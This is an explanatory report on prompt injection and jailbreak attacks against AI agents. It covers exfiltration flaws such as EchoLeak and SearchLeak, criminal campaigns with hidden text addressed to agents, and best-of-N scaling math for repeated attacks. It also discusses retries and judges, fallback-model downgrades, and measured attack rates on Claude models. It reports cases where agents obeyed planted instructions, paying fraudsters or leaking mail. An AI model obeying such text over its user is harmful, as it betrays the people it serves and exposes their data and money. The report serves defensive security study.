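|---|---|---|
| Label outside text in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Use only internal sources by default | Yes | No |
| Allow only approved formatting in answers | Yes | No |
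| Allow only approved web addresses | Not applicable | Yes |
| Strict content security policy | Not applicable | Yes |
| Load images only through a proxy that requires signed addresses | Not applicable | Yes |
| Ask a person to approve outside content | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor outgoing traffic for sensitive data | Not applicable | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, which conflicts with the "No" for using internal sources by default. Their "Yes" for approved web addresses depends on what is on the list. Copilot already had a list of approved domains, and EchoLeak sent the data out through one of them.

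Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, described EchoLeak as a case of the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would have prevented this leak. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, called the trifecta a helpful heuristic but pointed to research in which attacks worked with only two of the three present. He also said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

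Another attack on Copilot a year later used an approved service in much the same way. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), from the security company Varonis, describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that an attacker could exploit if the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot treated part of the link's address as a prompt, searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft's software neutralised such images only after the answer was complete, by which time the browser had already loaded the image. The list of approved domains included Bing, whose image search fetched the attacker's address.

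Taler writes that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it. Whatever Microsoft changed in 2025, at least one approved service would still fetch an address the attacker chose. Microsoft has since patched SearchLeak. According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), in August 2026 it also patched another Copilot flaw that Varonis had found, in which a crafted link could leak user data.

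### Attacks in the field in 2026

EchoLeak, sometimes described as a real-world exploit, worked on a commercial product, but only researchers are known to have used it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction for ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A hidden instruction in an email could lead the feature to search a user's Gmail inbox and send data to an outside address. The request carrying the data came from the service's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers could have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

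Researchers still publish such demonstrations often. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four in about ten days in July 2026. In one, a browser extension could fake a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail.

Criminals also use prompt injection, but many of their attempts are less ambitious than EchoLeak and aim to get a scam past an AI reviewer. Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the prompt injection attacks their company, Sublime Security, had been seeing were attempts to trick AI security tools into judging an email harmless. In May, an interviewee named Wescott told IT Brew about phishing emails padded with harmless text in a font too small for people to see, with "a few dozen" unique cases in a single week, but had not seen the trick work. Such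 padding may contain no instruction, so not every case is prompt injection in the strict sense.

Web pages carry planted instructions too. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, a March 2026 report by researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented 22 techniques for constructing these instructions. The researchers also described what they believed was the first observed use of prompt injection to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

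Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One used fake documentation for a Python library to persuade coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a bogus licence key. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and told agents to treat the fake site as the genuine one. Zscaler tested both sites with its own agent, running on 26 models. Four models made the fraudulent payment. Two judged the imitation site legitimate, but not when Zscaler gave them the genuine site for comparison.

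By October, attackers were also targeting agents that handle email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails impersonated a cybersecurity company, carried invoices for about $88,000 and mostly went to financial controllers. They tried to fool the human reader with fake reply chains and an expiring discount, and they included invisible text addressed to any AI agent that read the message.

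Criminals can buy tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. *Notes from Underground*, by the email security company Proofpoint, describes subscriptions on closed forums starting at about $150 a month. Proofpoint's researchers say that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation. They suggest that criminals have had little reason to change methods while deceiving people remains so effective.

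The available counts cover techniques, campaigns and messages, so they show that criminals are trying prompt injection but not how often it succeeds or how much money victims have lost. Zscaler's result of four models out of 26 comes from its own tests and doesn't show how many real agents paid.

Legitimate companies may plant instructions as well. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts to extract local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company did this as part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop.

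## Best-of-N sampling: how repeated attempts raise an attacker's success

An attacker whose text fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. The defence therefore has to hold every time. Retries protect an operator from brief tool failures in the same way, since only one call has to work.

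A single failed prompt injection proves little, because a model may resist a planted instruction once and follow it on a later try. Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, contrasts this with databases, which respond to the same injected command the same way each time. He therefore advises testers to send the same text, or small variations of it, several times.

### The US government's hijacking test

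In January 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which measures how much repeated attempts help an attacker hijack an agent. The tests used AgentDojo, the benchmark also used in the bit-flip study, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. While the agent worked on an ordinary request, it read planted text with instructions to do one of five things: send a harmless email to a stranger, run a malicious program, forward a login code, send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, or steal and delete the user's files and then demand a ransom.

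In CAISI's tests, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, the average success rate after 25 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%. Some attacks therefore probably had very little chance of working on any attempt. Success also varied widely among the five tasks.

Improving an attack's text can raise its success rate more than repeating the attack. CAISI's staff, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

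### Ten thousand attempts at a chatbot

The best-known study of repeated attempts, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), concerns chatbots. It studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. The researchers' program took a harmful request, made random surface changes that left it readable, and sent it to the model. It repeated this with new random changes until the model gave a harmful answer or the program reached its limit of 10,000 attempts for text. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and manually reviewed every answer that an automatic grader flagged.

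A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Best-of-N sampling succeeded within 10,000 altered attempts on 78% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% of those to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 89% of those to GPT-4o. A hundred attempts were enough for 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of those to GPT-4o, where they cost $9. Altered images and recordings of the requests also worked, although images worked less well than text.

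These models are now old, but repeated attempts still help attackers against newer ones. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed planted texts succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks against seven web-browsing agents, and up to 64 attempts that adapted to the agent's responses raised this to between 31% and 95%. Attackers can also easily make many attempts. In a public competition whose data CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models.

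Hughes and colleagues also found that, with 500 attempts per request, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones on the strongest text models. Part of the explanation is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model nearly always picks the likeliest token, and resending an unaltered request gained the attacker almost nothing. Altered requests still worked at temperature 0, though their success rate was 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at the normal setting, depending on the text model. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can still vary the input, and a slightly different input can lead to a different answer.

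When the researchers resent the successful prompts at normal temperature, the prompts produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The attack mostly works by drawing many times from a distribution in which harmful answers are unlikely but possible.

Success rose with N in a regular way, which Hughes and colleagues described with a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

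When ASR@N is close to 100%, the left side is roughly the share of requests that the attacker hasn't yet broken. If b is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves that share. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at the limit of 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually did very well.

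### Why an average misleads

Hughes and colleagues drew their attempts independently, but the success rate they measured followed a power law, which rises much more slowly than the formula for independent attempts. The two are compatible because p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, differs between targets.

Suppose an agent faces 100 attack scenarios. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success in 90 of them and a 20% chance in the other 10, so the average is 2.09%. Putting this average into the formula gives a very different result from applying the formula to each scenario and then averaging.

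| Attempts per scenario | Formula applied to the average rate | True share of scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 87.9% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 66.9% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The ten easy scenarios account for nearly all of the 2.09% average. After 20 attempts the attacker has broken almost all of them, and breaking them again doesn't raise the count. The count then grows slowly, because further gains depend on the 90 hard scenarios. Whenever success rates vary across scenarios, applying the formula to the average rate overstates success for more than one attempt.

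A tester can also underestimate an attacker's success. Suppose the tester tries each scenario 100 times and uses each observed rate to forecast the result of 1,000 attempts. About 81 of the 90 hard scenarios will show no success, so the forecast will give them a success rate of zero. It will predict that the attacker succeeds in about 19% of scenarios, when the true figure is 67%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that such variation explains the power law. They reanalysed the data from Hughes and colleagues and data on models that made repeated attempts at mathematics problems. For each request or problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over targets follows a power law only if enough targets have success rates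 very close to zero. The exponent is b if the density of targets near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

This also explains the exception of Llama 3 8B, where success rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of nearly unbreakable requests slowed the rise in average success.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

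Feng, Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (January 2026). They assume that success rates across targets follow a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Its density at success rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and a small α means that many targets have rates near zero.

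A target with rate p withstands N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. To find the share of all targets that withstand N attempts, we multiply the density by (1 − p)^N and add up over all values of p. The multiplication only changes β to β + N, so the result is another Beta curve, and the sum is a ratio of two known constants:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. As N grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), which leaves:

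1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average success rate per attempt is 9%, and the attacker breaks about 74% of targets within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000. For large N, about 40% of the unbroken targets remain unbroken after each tenfold increase in attempts, because 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4.

A forecaster can also start from a measured result. If n attempts give ASR@n, the law predicts:

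1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested this on the 159 HarmBench requests, using three attack methods, two models and two automatic graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Forecasts based on each request's observed rate had an average error of 12.04 points, because a request with no successes so far was assumed never to succeed. In the worst of the twelve combinations, their method predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%.

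They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one trained attack beat random surface changes on the first attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the 15th. Within 1,000 attempts, random changes succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained attack on 75.2%. A test limited to one attempt can therefore misidentify the most dangerous attack.

The fitted values are specific to one combination of attack, model, grader and set of requests, so the forecast no longer applies if an attacker changes method. This limits the forecast's use for agents, whose attackers choose both the text and the goal.

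### The dispute over the curve's shape

Later papers in 2026 questioned whether the curve is a power law at all. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law when the attacker only samples repeatedly. When the attacker also adds specially optimised text to the request, an exponential factor can appear:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

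The constant μ depends on the safest targets. If some targets come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and the power law remains. If even the safest target has some minimum failure rate, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. The example with 100 scenarios falls into the second case because no scenario has a rate below 0.1%. In experiments by Halder and colleagues, the optimised text also produced the exponential factor in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack.

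In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponent is not fixed and that the exponential phase can come from using too few requests. Biroli models the targets' success rates as roughly log-normal, which puts fewer targets near zero than the Beta distribution does. Under this model, the exponent grows slowly with N. To test this, Biroli made 10,000 altered attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two small Qwen models. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli's law, fitted to the first 100 alterations, predicted the share of requests that still had no successful attempt at larger N to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta law was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other.

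The shape of the curve also proved more reliable than its height. One automatic grader flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, while a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same answers. When people checked samples, they judged 14% of the first grader's flags to be harmful, compared with 79% of the second's. Biroli's law still gave better forecasts than the alternatives with the stricter grader.

The exponential phase occurs because any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once the attacker has probably broken all the others, the average depends on that request, whose chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with further attempts. Halder and colleagues would agree with this arithmetic. The disagreement is over whether the minimum chance of failure is a property of the model under attack or only of the list of requests.

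A longer list of requests can help settle this, because the minimum will fall as harder requests are added if it depends on the list, but stay the same if it is a property of the model. Biroli compared random subsets of different sizes and found that the exponential phase began later in larger subsets. However, these attacks used random changes, and Biroli says the paper's model doesn't describe attacks that refine their text step by step, as Halder and colleagues' optimised attacks do. The result is good evidence about plain repeated sampling, but it leaves Halder and colleagues' main claim open.

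In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran propose another curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. They measure the attacker's computing effort instead of the number of attempts, so their curve isn't a direct alternative to the others.

For someone defending a system, these theories differ mainly in their forecasts. If the exponent grows, a fixed power law fitted to a small test will understate a persistent attacker's success, as Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did for the weaker models. The dispute also concerns averages over many targets, whereas a company that runs one agent is a single target. If each attempt on that agent has the same independent chance p above zero of succeeding, then under all of these theories the chance that it resists every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

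### Attempts count only if they differ

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if their outcomes can differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that they initially overlooked this and sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The stored answers were all genuine, but they amounted to one attempt copied 100 times, so the researchers raised the temperature and ran the experiment again.

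One simple recommended check is to count the distinct answers to each request and divide by N. After the correction, the typical value was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same refusal message also produces identical answers.

Resending one fixed prompt raises an attacker's success less than making independent attempts. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found a planted instruction that a small open-weight model followed about half the time. They estimated that ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in 99.6% of cases, compared with 93.6% for resending one fixed prompt ten times. Some prompts work more often than others, so an attacker who keeps using one may be stuck with a poor one. The estimates rest on only 24 samples for each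 type of attack.

### When the system retries for the attacker

Agent software often gives an attacker extra attempts. Suppose a program checks whether the invoice agent has filled in a payment form correctly and reruns the task if it hasn't. A supplier who sends a poisoned invoice once then gets several chances to steer the agent.

Let q be the probability that a run follows the planted text and passes the check, and h the probability that a run is honest and passes. A run fails the check with probability f = 1 − q − h. If the runs are independent, the program accepts a steered result on the first run with probability q, on the second with probability f × q, on the third with probability f² × q, and so on. If it retries until something passes, the total is:

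q × (1 + f + f² + …) = q / (1 − f) = q / (q + h)

With q = 2% and h = 18%, retries raise the attacker's chance of success from 2% to 10%. Limiting the number of runs reduces this increase.

| Maximum runs | Steered result accepted | Honest result accepted | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 60.5% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 80.3% | 10.7% |
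| No limit | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

In every row, 10% of accepted results are steered. Retrying doesn't make an accepted result less trustworthy, but it replaces failures with accepted results, including some that the attacker has steered. That may be acceptable if the agent is drafting a summary, but it probably isn't if the agent is sending money.

Retries do little harm when honest runs usually pass. If each attempt has a 97% chance of passing with an honest result (h) and a 2% chance of passing with a steered one (q), unlimited retries raise the attacker's chance only from 2% to 2.02%. Retries are more dangerous when tasks are difficult or checks are strict, because more attempts fail and are repeated. The attacker may also be able to lower h by sending a document that is hard to process honestly. If h falls to 2% while q stays at 2%, half of the accepted results are steered.

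Planted text can also make an agent keep trying for longer. In *LoopTrap* (2026), text adapted to the user's task made agents take two to four times as many steps. An operator who estimates the number of attempts from normal traffic may therefore underestimate the number for a poisoned document.

The worst case arises when a program treats a model's correct refusal as a malfunction and reruns the task, which gives the attacker another attempt. Suppose a model recognises a planted instruction and stops 95% of the time, and follows it the other 5%. If the program reruns the task after each stop, up to five runs in all, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%.

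### Letting a judge choose

Some operators also use best-of-N sampling to improve quality. Their systems produce several answers, and another model, called a judge, picks the best. The effect on security depends on the judge. Suppose planted text steers each of five independent answers with probability 10%. If the judge never picks a steered answer when an unsteered one is available, the attacker succeeds only when all five are steered, which happens once in 100,000 cases. If the judge picks at random, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. If the judge always picks a steered answer when there is one, the attacker succeeds 41% of the time.

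Even without an attacker, LLM judges can be poor at picking the best of several answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) finds that selection helps when the candidates differ in quality and the judge can detect the differences. In one example, the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90 and the average is 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same top score is effectively choosing at random, so the expected quality of its choice is 0.74.

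Selection can also favour errors the judge misses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports tests in which judges scored 1,920 candidate solutions to programming problems and the researchers kept the top-scoring one of each 16. With some wordings of the judge's instructions, this selection widened the gap between the share of solutions the judge approved and the share that were correct. A convincing wrong answer is more likely to appear among 16 candidates than in one, and the judge then picks it because it looks convincing.

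An attacker can try to steer the judge as well as the agent. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey, describes an attack in which someone who controls one candidate answer gets the judge to choose it without knowing the others. If the judge reads the same poisoned document as the agent, the planted text can target both. The judge then errs towards the same answer as the agent, so the steered answers may get the highest scores.

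In *SecInfer*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary best-of-N selection gave limited protection against prompt injection. They explain that such methods assume errors are independent and benign, and that an injection breaks this assumption. A model that scores answers for general quality may also rate an answer steered by the injection highly.

Their alternative changes both steps. The model answers each question five times, each time under a system prompt drawn at random from a varied set, so that the answers vary more than they would from random sampling alone. For questions with free-form answers, the software groups similar answers, takes one from each group, and asks a judge which best fits the user's original request. This reduced attack success to nearly zero on four models, including when the attacker knew the method. In one case, the attacker had steered four of the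 five answers and the judge still chose the fifth.

The judge can do this because the attacker's task usually differs from the user's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work when the two tasks have the same type and the same possible answers. An instruction to report a slightly wrong invoice total would probably cause a similar problem, because the wrong total still answers the user's question.

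### Limits, alarms and changed inputs

An operator can limit the number of attempts. Since ASR@N is never more than N × p, an operator who estimates p at 0.1% and accepts a total risk of 1% can allow 10 attempts. This works only if the estimate of p holds for the attacker's best text against that particular agent. The count must also include the system's own retries, since two emails that the software processes five times each amount to ten attempts. A limit per sender does little against someone with many addresses. Even if 1,000 companies each allow only one attempt at 0.1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding against at least one of them.

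The same problem affects human approval. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an agent under an attacker's full control that kept asking a person to approve harmful actions, with no other protection. They assumed that the reviewer initially missed about one bad request in ten and became less careful as requests accumulated. Without a limit on requests, the agent always got a severe action approved eventually. When the software automatically denied everything after a set number of requests, its success rate was 17% with a limit of one request, 37% with two, 73% with four and 98% with eight. The limit of one request reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. These figures depend on the assumed reviewer, but they suggest that the limit has to be very low if approval is the only protection.

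Attackers can exploit limits on the number of attempts. *ActGuard* (2026) tests a defence that audits an agent's planned actions and has the agent choose again if it finds a problem. Repeating the planted text many times triggered more audits and new choices, until some tasks reached the maximum number of attempts and ended unfinished. In such a case, the attacker prevents some work but doesn't get the agent to do anything harmful.

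Alarms make failed attempts costly for the attacker. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, a failed attempt sets off an alarm with probability d, and the first alarm ends the attack. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p = 1% and d = 20%, the attacker has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before an alarm stops the attempts. If d is only 5%, the chance is 17%. An attacker who could try forever would eventually succeed. The alarm has to lead to a change, such as blocking the sender and removing the message from everything the agent can search, because an alarm that only restarts the task gives the attacker another attempt.

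Operators can also watch for signs that an attack is close to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to produce a particular harmful output for each query. The researchers suggest tracking the highest of these probabilities during use, which might warn operators before the first failure. The forecasts assume that future queries resemble past ones, but an attacker can send queries that don't.

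A retry is safer if it changes what the agent reads. After a suspicious failure, the invoice agent could run again without the supplier's small print, or take the amount from the company's own purchase order. If neither is possible, the program can pass the invoice to a person. A second run on the same text has the same p as the first, and only changing the input or the agent's powers can reduce it.

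An attacker's success over repeated attempts also depends on how the system makes its safety decisions. Zhang and colleagues compared a defence that has the model judge a request and answer it in a single output with a separate classifier that screens the request first. On one model, the single-output defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. Within 100 attempts, however, attackers got past the single-output defence on 12 of 100 harmful requests and past the classifier on 10. The classifier let through far more attempts, but they were concentrated on fewer requests. The single-output defence generated a new verdict on each attempt, with the same randomness as the answer, so each attempt was another chance of a wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate screening step that gives the same verdict on the same input. They didn't measure how much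 delay this step adds or how many requests it wrongly refuses.

Aljumaily and colleagues used tests with real models to estimate how much repeated attempts help an attacker against different kinds of protection. They gave an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 13 tasks that contained planted instructions. For each protection, they chose the most successful of their fixed attacks, measured how often it worked on each task, and calculated the chance of at least one success in several independent attempts.

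| Protection | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Warning, with untrusted text marked | 44% | 52% | 60% |
| Marked text and a model that detects injections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed checks on the details of each action | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Fixed rules that allow only what the user's task needs | 8% | 8% | 8% |

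The attacks didn't adapt to the protections, so the zero for the detector is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who works to get past it. Unlike the warnings, the two sets of fixed checks give the same verdict whenever the agent proposes the same action, so repeating a blocked action achieves nothing, however often the model follows the planted text. The remaining 8% is one task out of 13, in which the agent had permission to write a status report and the planted text told it to write something false.

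## Measured attack rates on Claude models when the attacker improves

Aljumaily and colleagues used fixed attacks, but Anthropic also tests its Claude models against an automated attacker that learns which wording works. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report dated 1 September, gives results for two versions of this attacker on the same tasks, one much stronger than the other. These results describe a model that is now one release old, because Anthropic announced an upgrade on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

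### Two attackers on the same coding tasks

The coding test has 40 scenarios in which a coding agent encounters planted text. The attacker is Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that searches for wording that works, trains on its own results and draws on human insights. Gray Swan trained it on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones. It made 200 attempts per scenario, or 8,000 per model.

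Anthropic reports two rates from these runs. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, which matters to an attacker who can send one message. The per-scenario rate is the number of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded. It measures ASR@200 directly and matters to an attacker who can keep trying.

Anthropic also ran each test with and without prompt injection probes, which inspect every tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

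Opus 5 followed the planted text in 2.68% of attempts when it ran without probes and with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The roughly 210 successful attacks fell in 27 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, that many successes would have reached nearly all 40, so the other 13 were much harder to break.

Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model and scenarios, this version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and in all 40 scenarios. The table gives both rates for four models, all with thinking enabled.

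| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 2.42%, 20 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
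| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 0.09%, 5 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

The stronger attacker also changed the ranking of the models. Without probes, Opus 5 was the second most robust of the four against the earlier attacker but the least robust against the stronger one. A company that chose Opus 5 over Fable 5.1 based on the earlier figures would have chosen the model more vulnerable to the stronger attacker.

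The probes blocked about 85% of the earlier attacker's successes against Opus 5 and about 80% of the stronger attacker's. But the stronger attacker succeeded so often without the probes that the remaining 20% of its successes still amounted to 18.21% of attempts. The per-scenario count for Opus 5 did not change, because 200 attempts at a success rate near 18% will almost certainly include at least one success.

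The probes helped Sonnet 5 much less, blocking only about 19% of the stronger attacker's successes. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The attacks that work on a resistant model may be the ones that look least like instructions, which would also make them the hardest for the probes to flag. In that case the model and the probes tend to miss the same attacks, and their combined miss rate is higher than the product of their separate miss rates. Anthropic also doesn't say whether Shade trained with the probes switched on. If it didn't, the columns with probes show how they perform against an attacker that hasn't adapted to them.

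Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test with a highly permissive threat model, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios the test uses. Anthropic still plans to make this attacker its main coding benchmark.

### The older model behind Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, dated 24 July, reported that the earlier attacker succeeded against the model in 0.56% of attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios. By September these figures had risen to 2.68% and 27. Sonnet 5's figures were nearly identical in both months, at about 0.3% of attempts and 7 scenarios, so the attacker had probably not improved in between.

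The main difference was that the September tests included a fallback model and the July tests did not. Anthropic's most capable models run behind classifiers that look for dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, such as help with an attack on public infrastructure. When the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, the software can send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. In the September tests, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the valid requests to Opus 5, 95% of those to Fable 5.1, 99% of those to Fable 5 and none of those to Sonnet 5.

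Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable to this attacker than Opus 5. In the July test, it followed the planted text in 7.03% of attempts. Sending 57% of requests to a model with that rate would produce an overall rate of about 4%, which is more than enough to account for the rise in Opus 5's figure.

The row for Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker therefore measures almost entirely Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 answered, 9.77% of attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1 itself answered only 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded.

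With the stronger attacker, too, every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 test came through replies from Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. Since 56.87% of all attempts succeeded, Opus 4.8 must have followed the planted text in roughly nine out of ten requests it handled.

The effect of a fallback can be written as a weighted average. If f is the share of requests that go to the backup, then:

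Overall attack success rate = (1 − f) × (rate for the main model) + f × (rate for the backup)

Engineers usually provide a backup for outages, which don't depend on a request's content. If the main model is down 1% of the time, f, the share of requests that go to the backup, is 1%, and a somewhat worse backup hardly affects the total. Here, f depends on how a classifier judges the text. If the classifier reads planted text together with the rest of the prompt, an attacker can include text that triggers it, which pushes f towards 100% and leaves the agent as vulnerable as its backup. This resembles a downgrade attack in network security, in which an attacker gets two computers to fall back on older, weaker encryption.

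Anthropic doesn't report that Shade triggered the classifier deliberately, and security-related coding tasks may trigger it on their own. An attacker would benefit from the trigger in either case.

The 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled without a successful attack aren't a random sample, because the classifier selected which requests stayed with the model. They may have carried weaker attacks than the ones it diverted, so these figures don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the other 64%. The result is still encouraging, because attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves in the same test.

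The combined figure is the relevant one for users, because the product includes the fallback. Anthropic writes that it is working on how its classifiers interact. An operator building a similar system could give the backup model fewer tools, or have the agent stop and tell the user when a classifier blocks a request containing untrusted input. Either would be less convenient for users when the block was a false alarm.

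### The Gray Swan benchmark

A second test uses a fixed set of human-written attacks. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which participants try to hijack agents, and it builds a benchmark from the attacks that work on many models. The September version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, covering coding, tool use and computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

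Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker finds a successful attack within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

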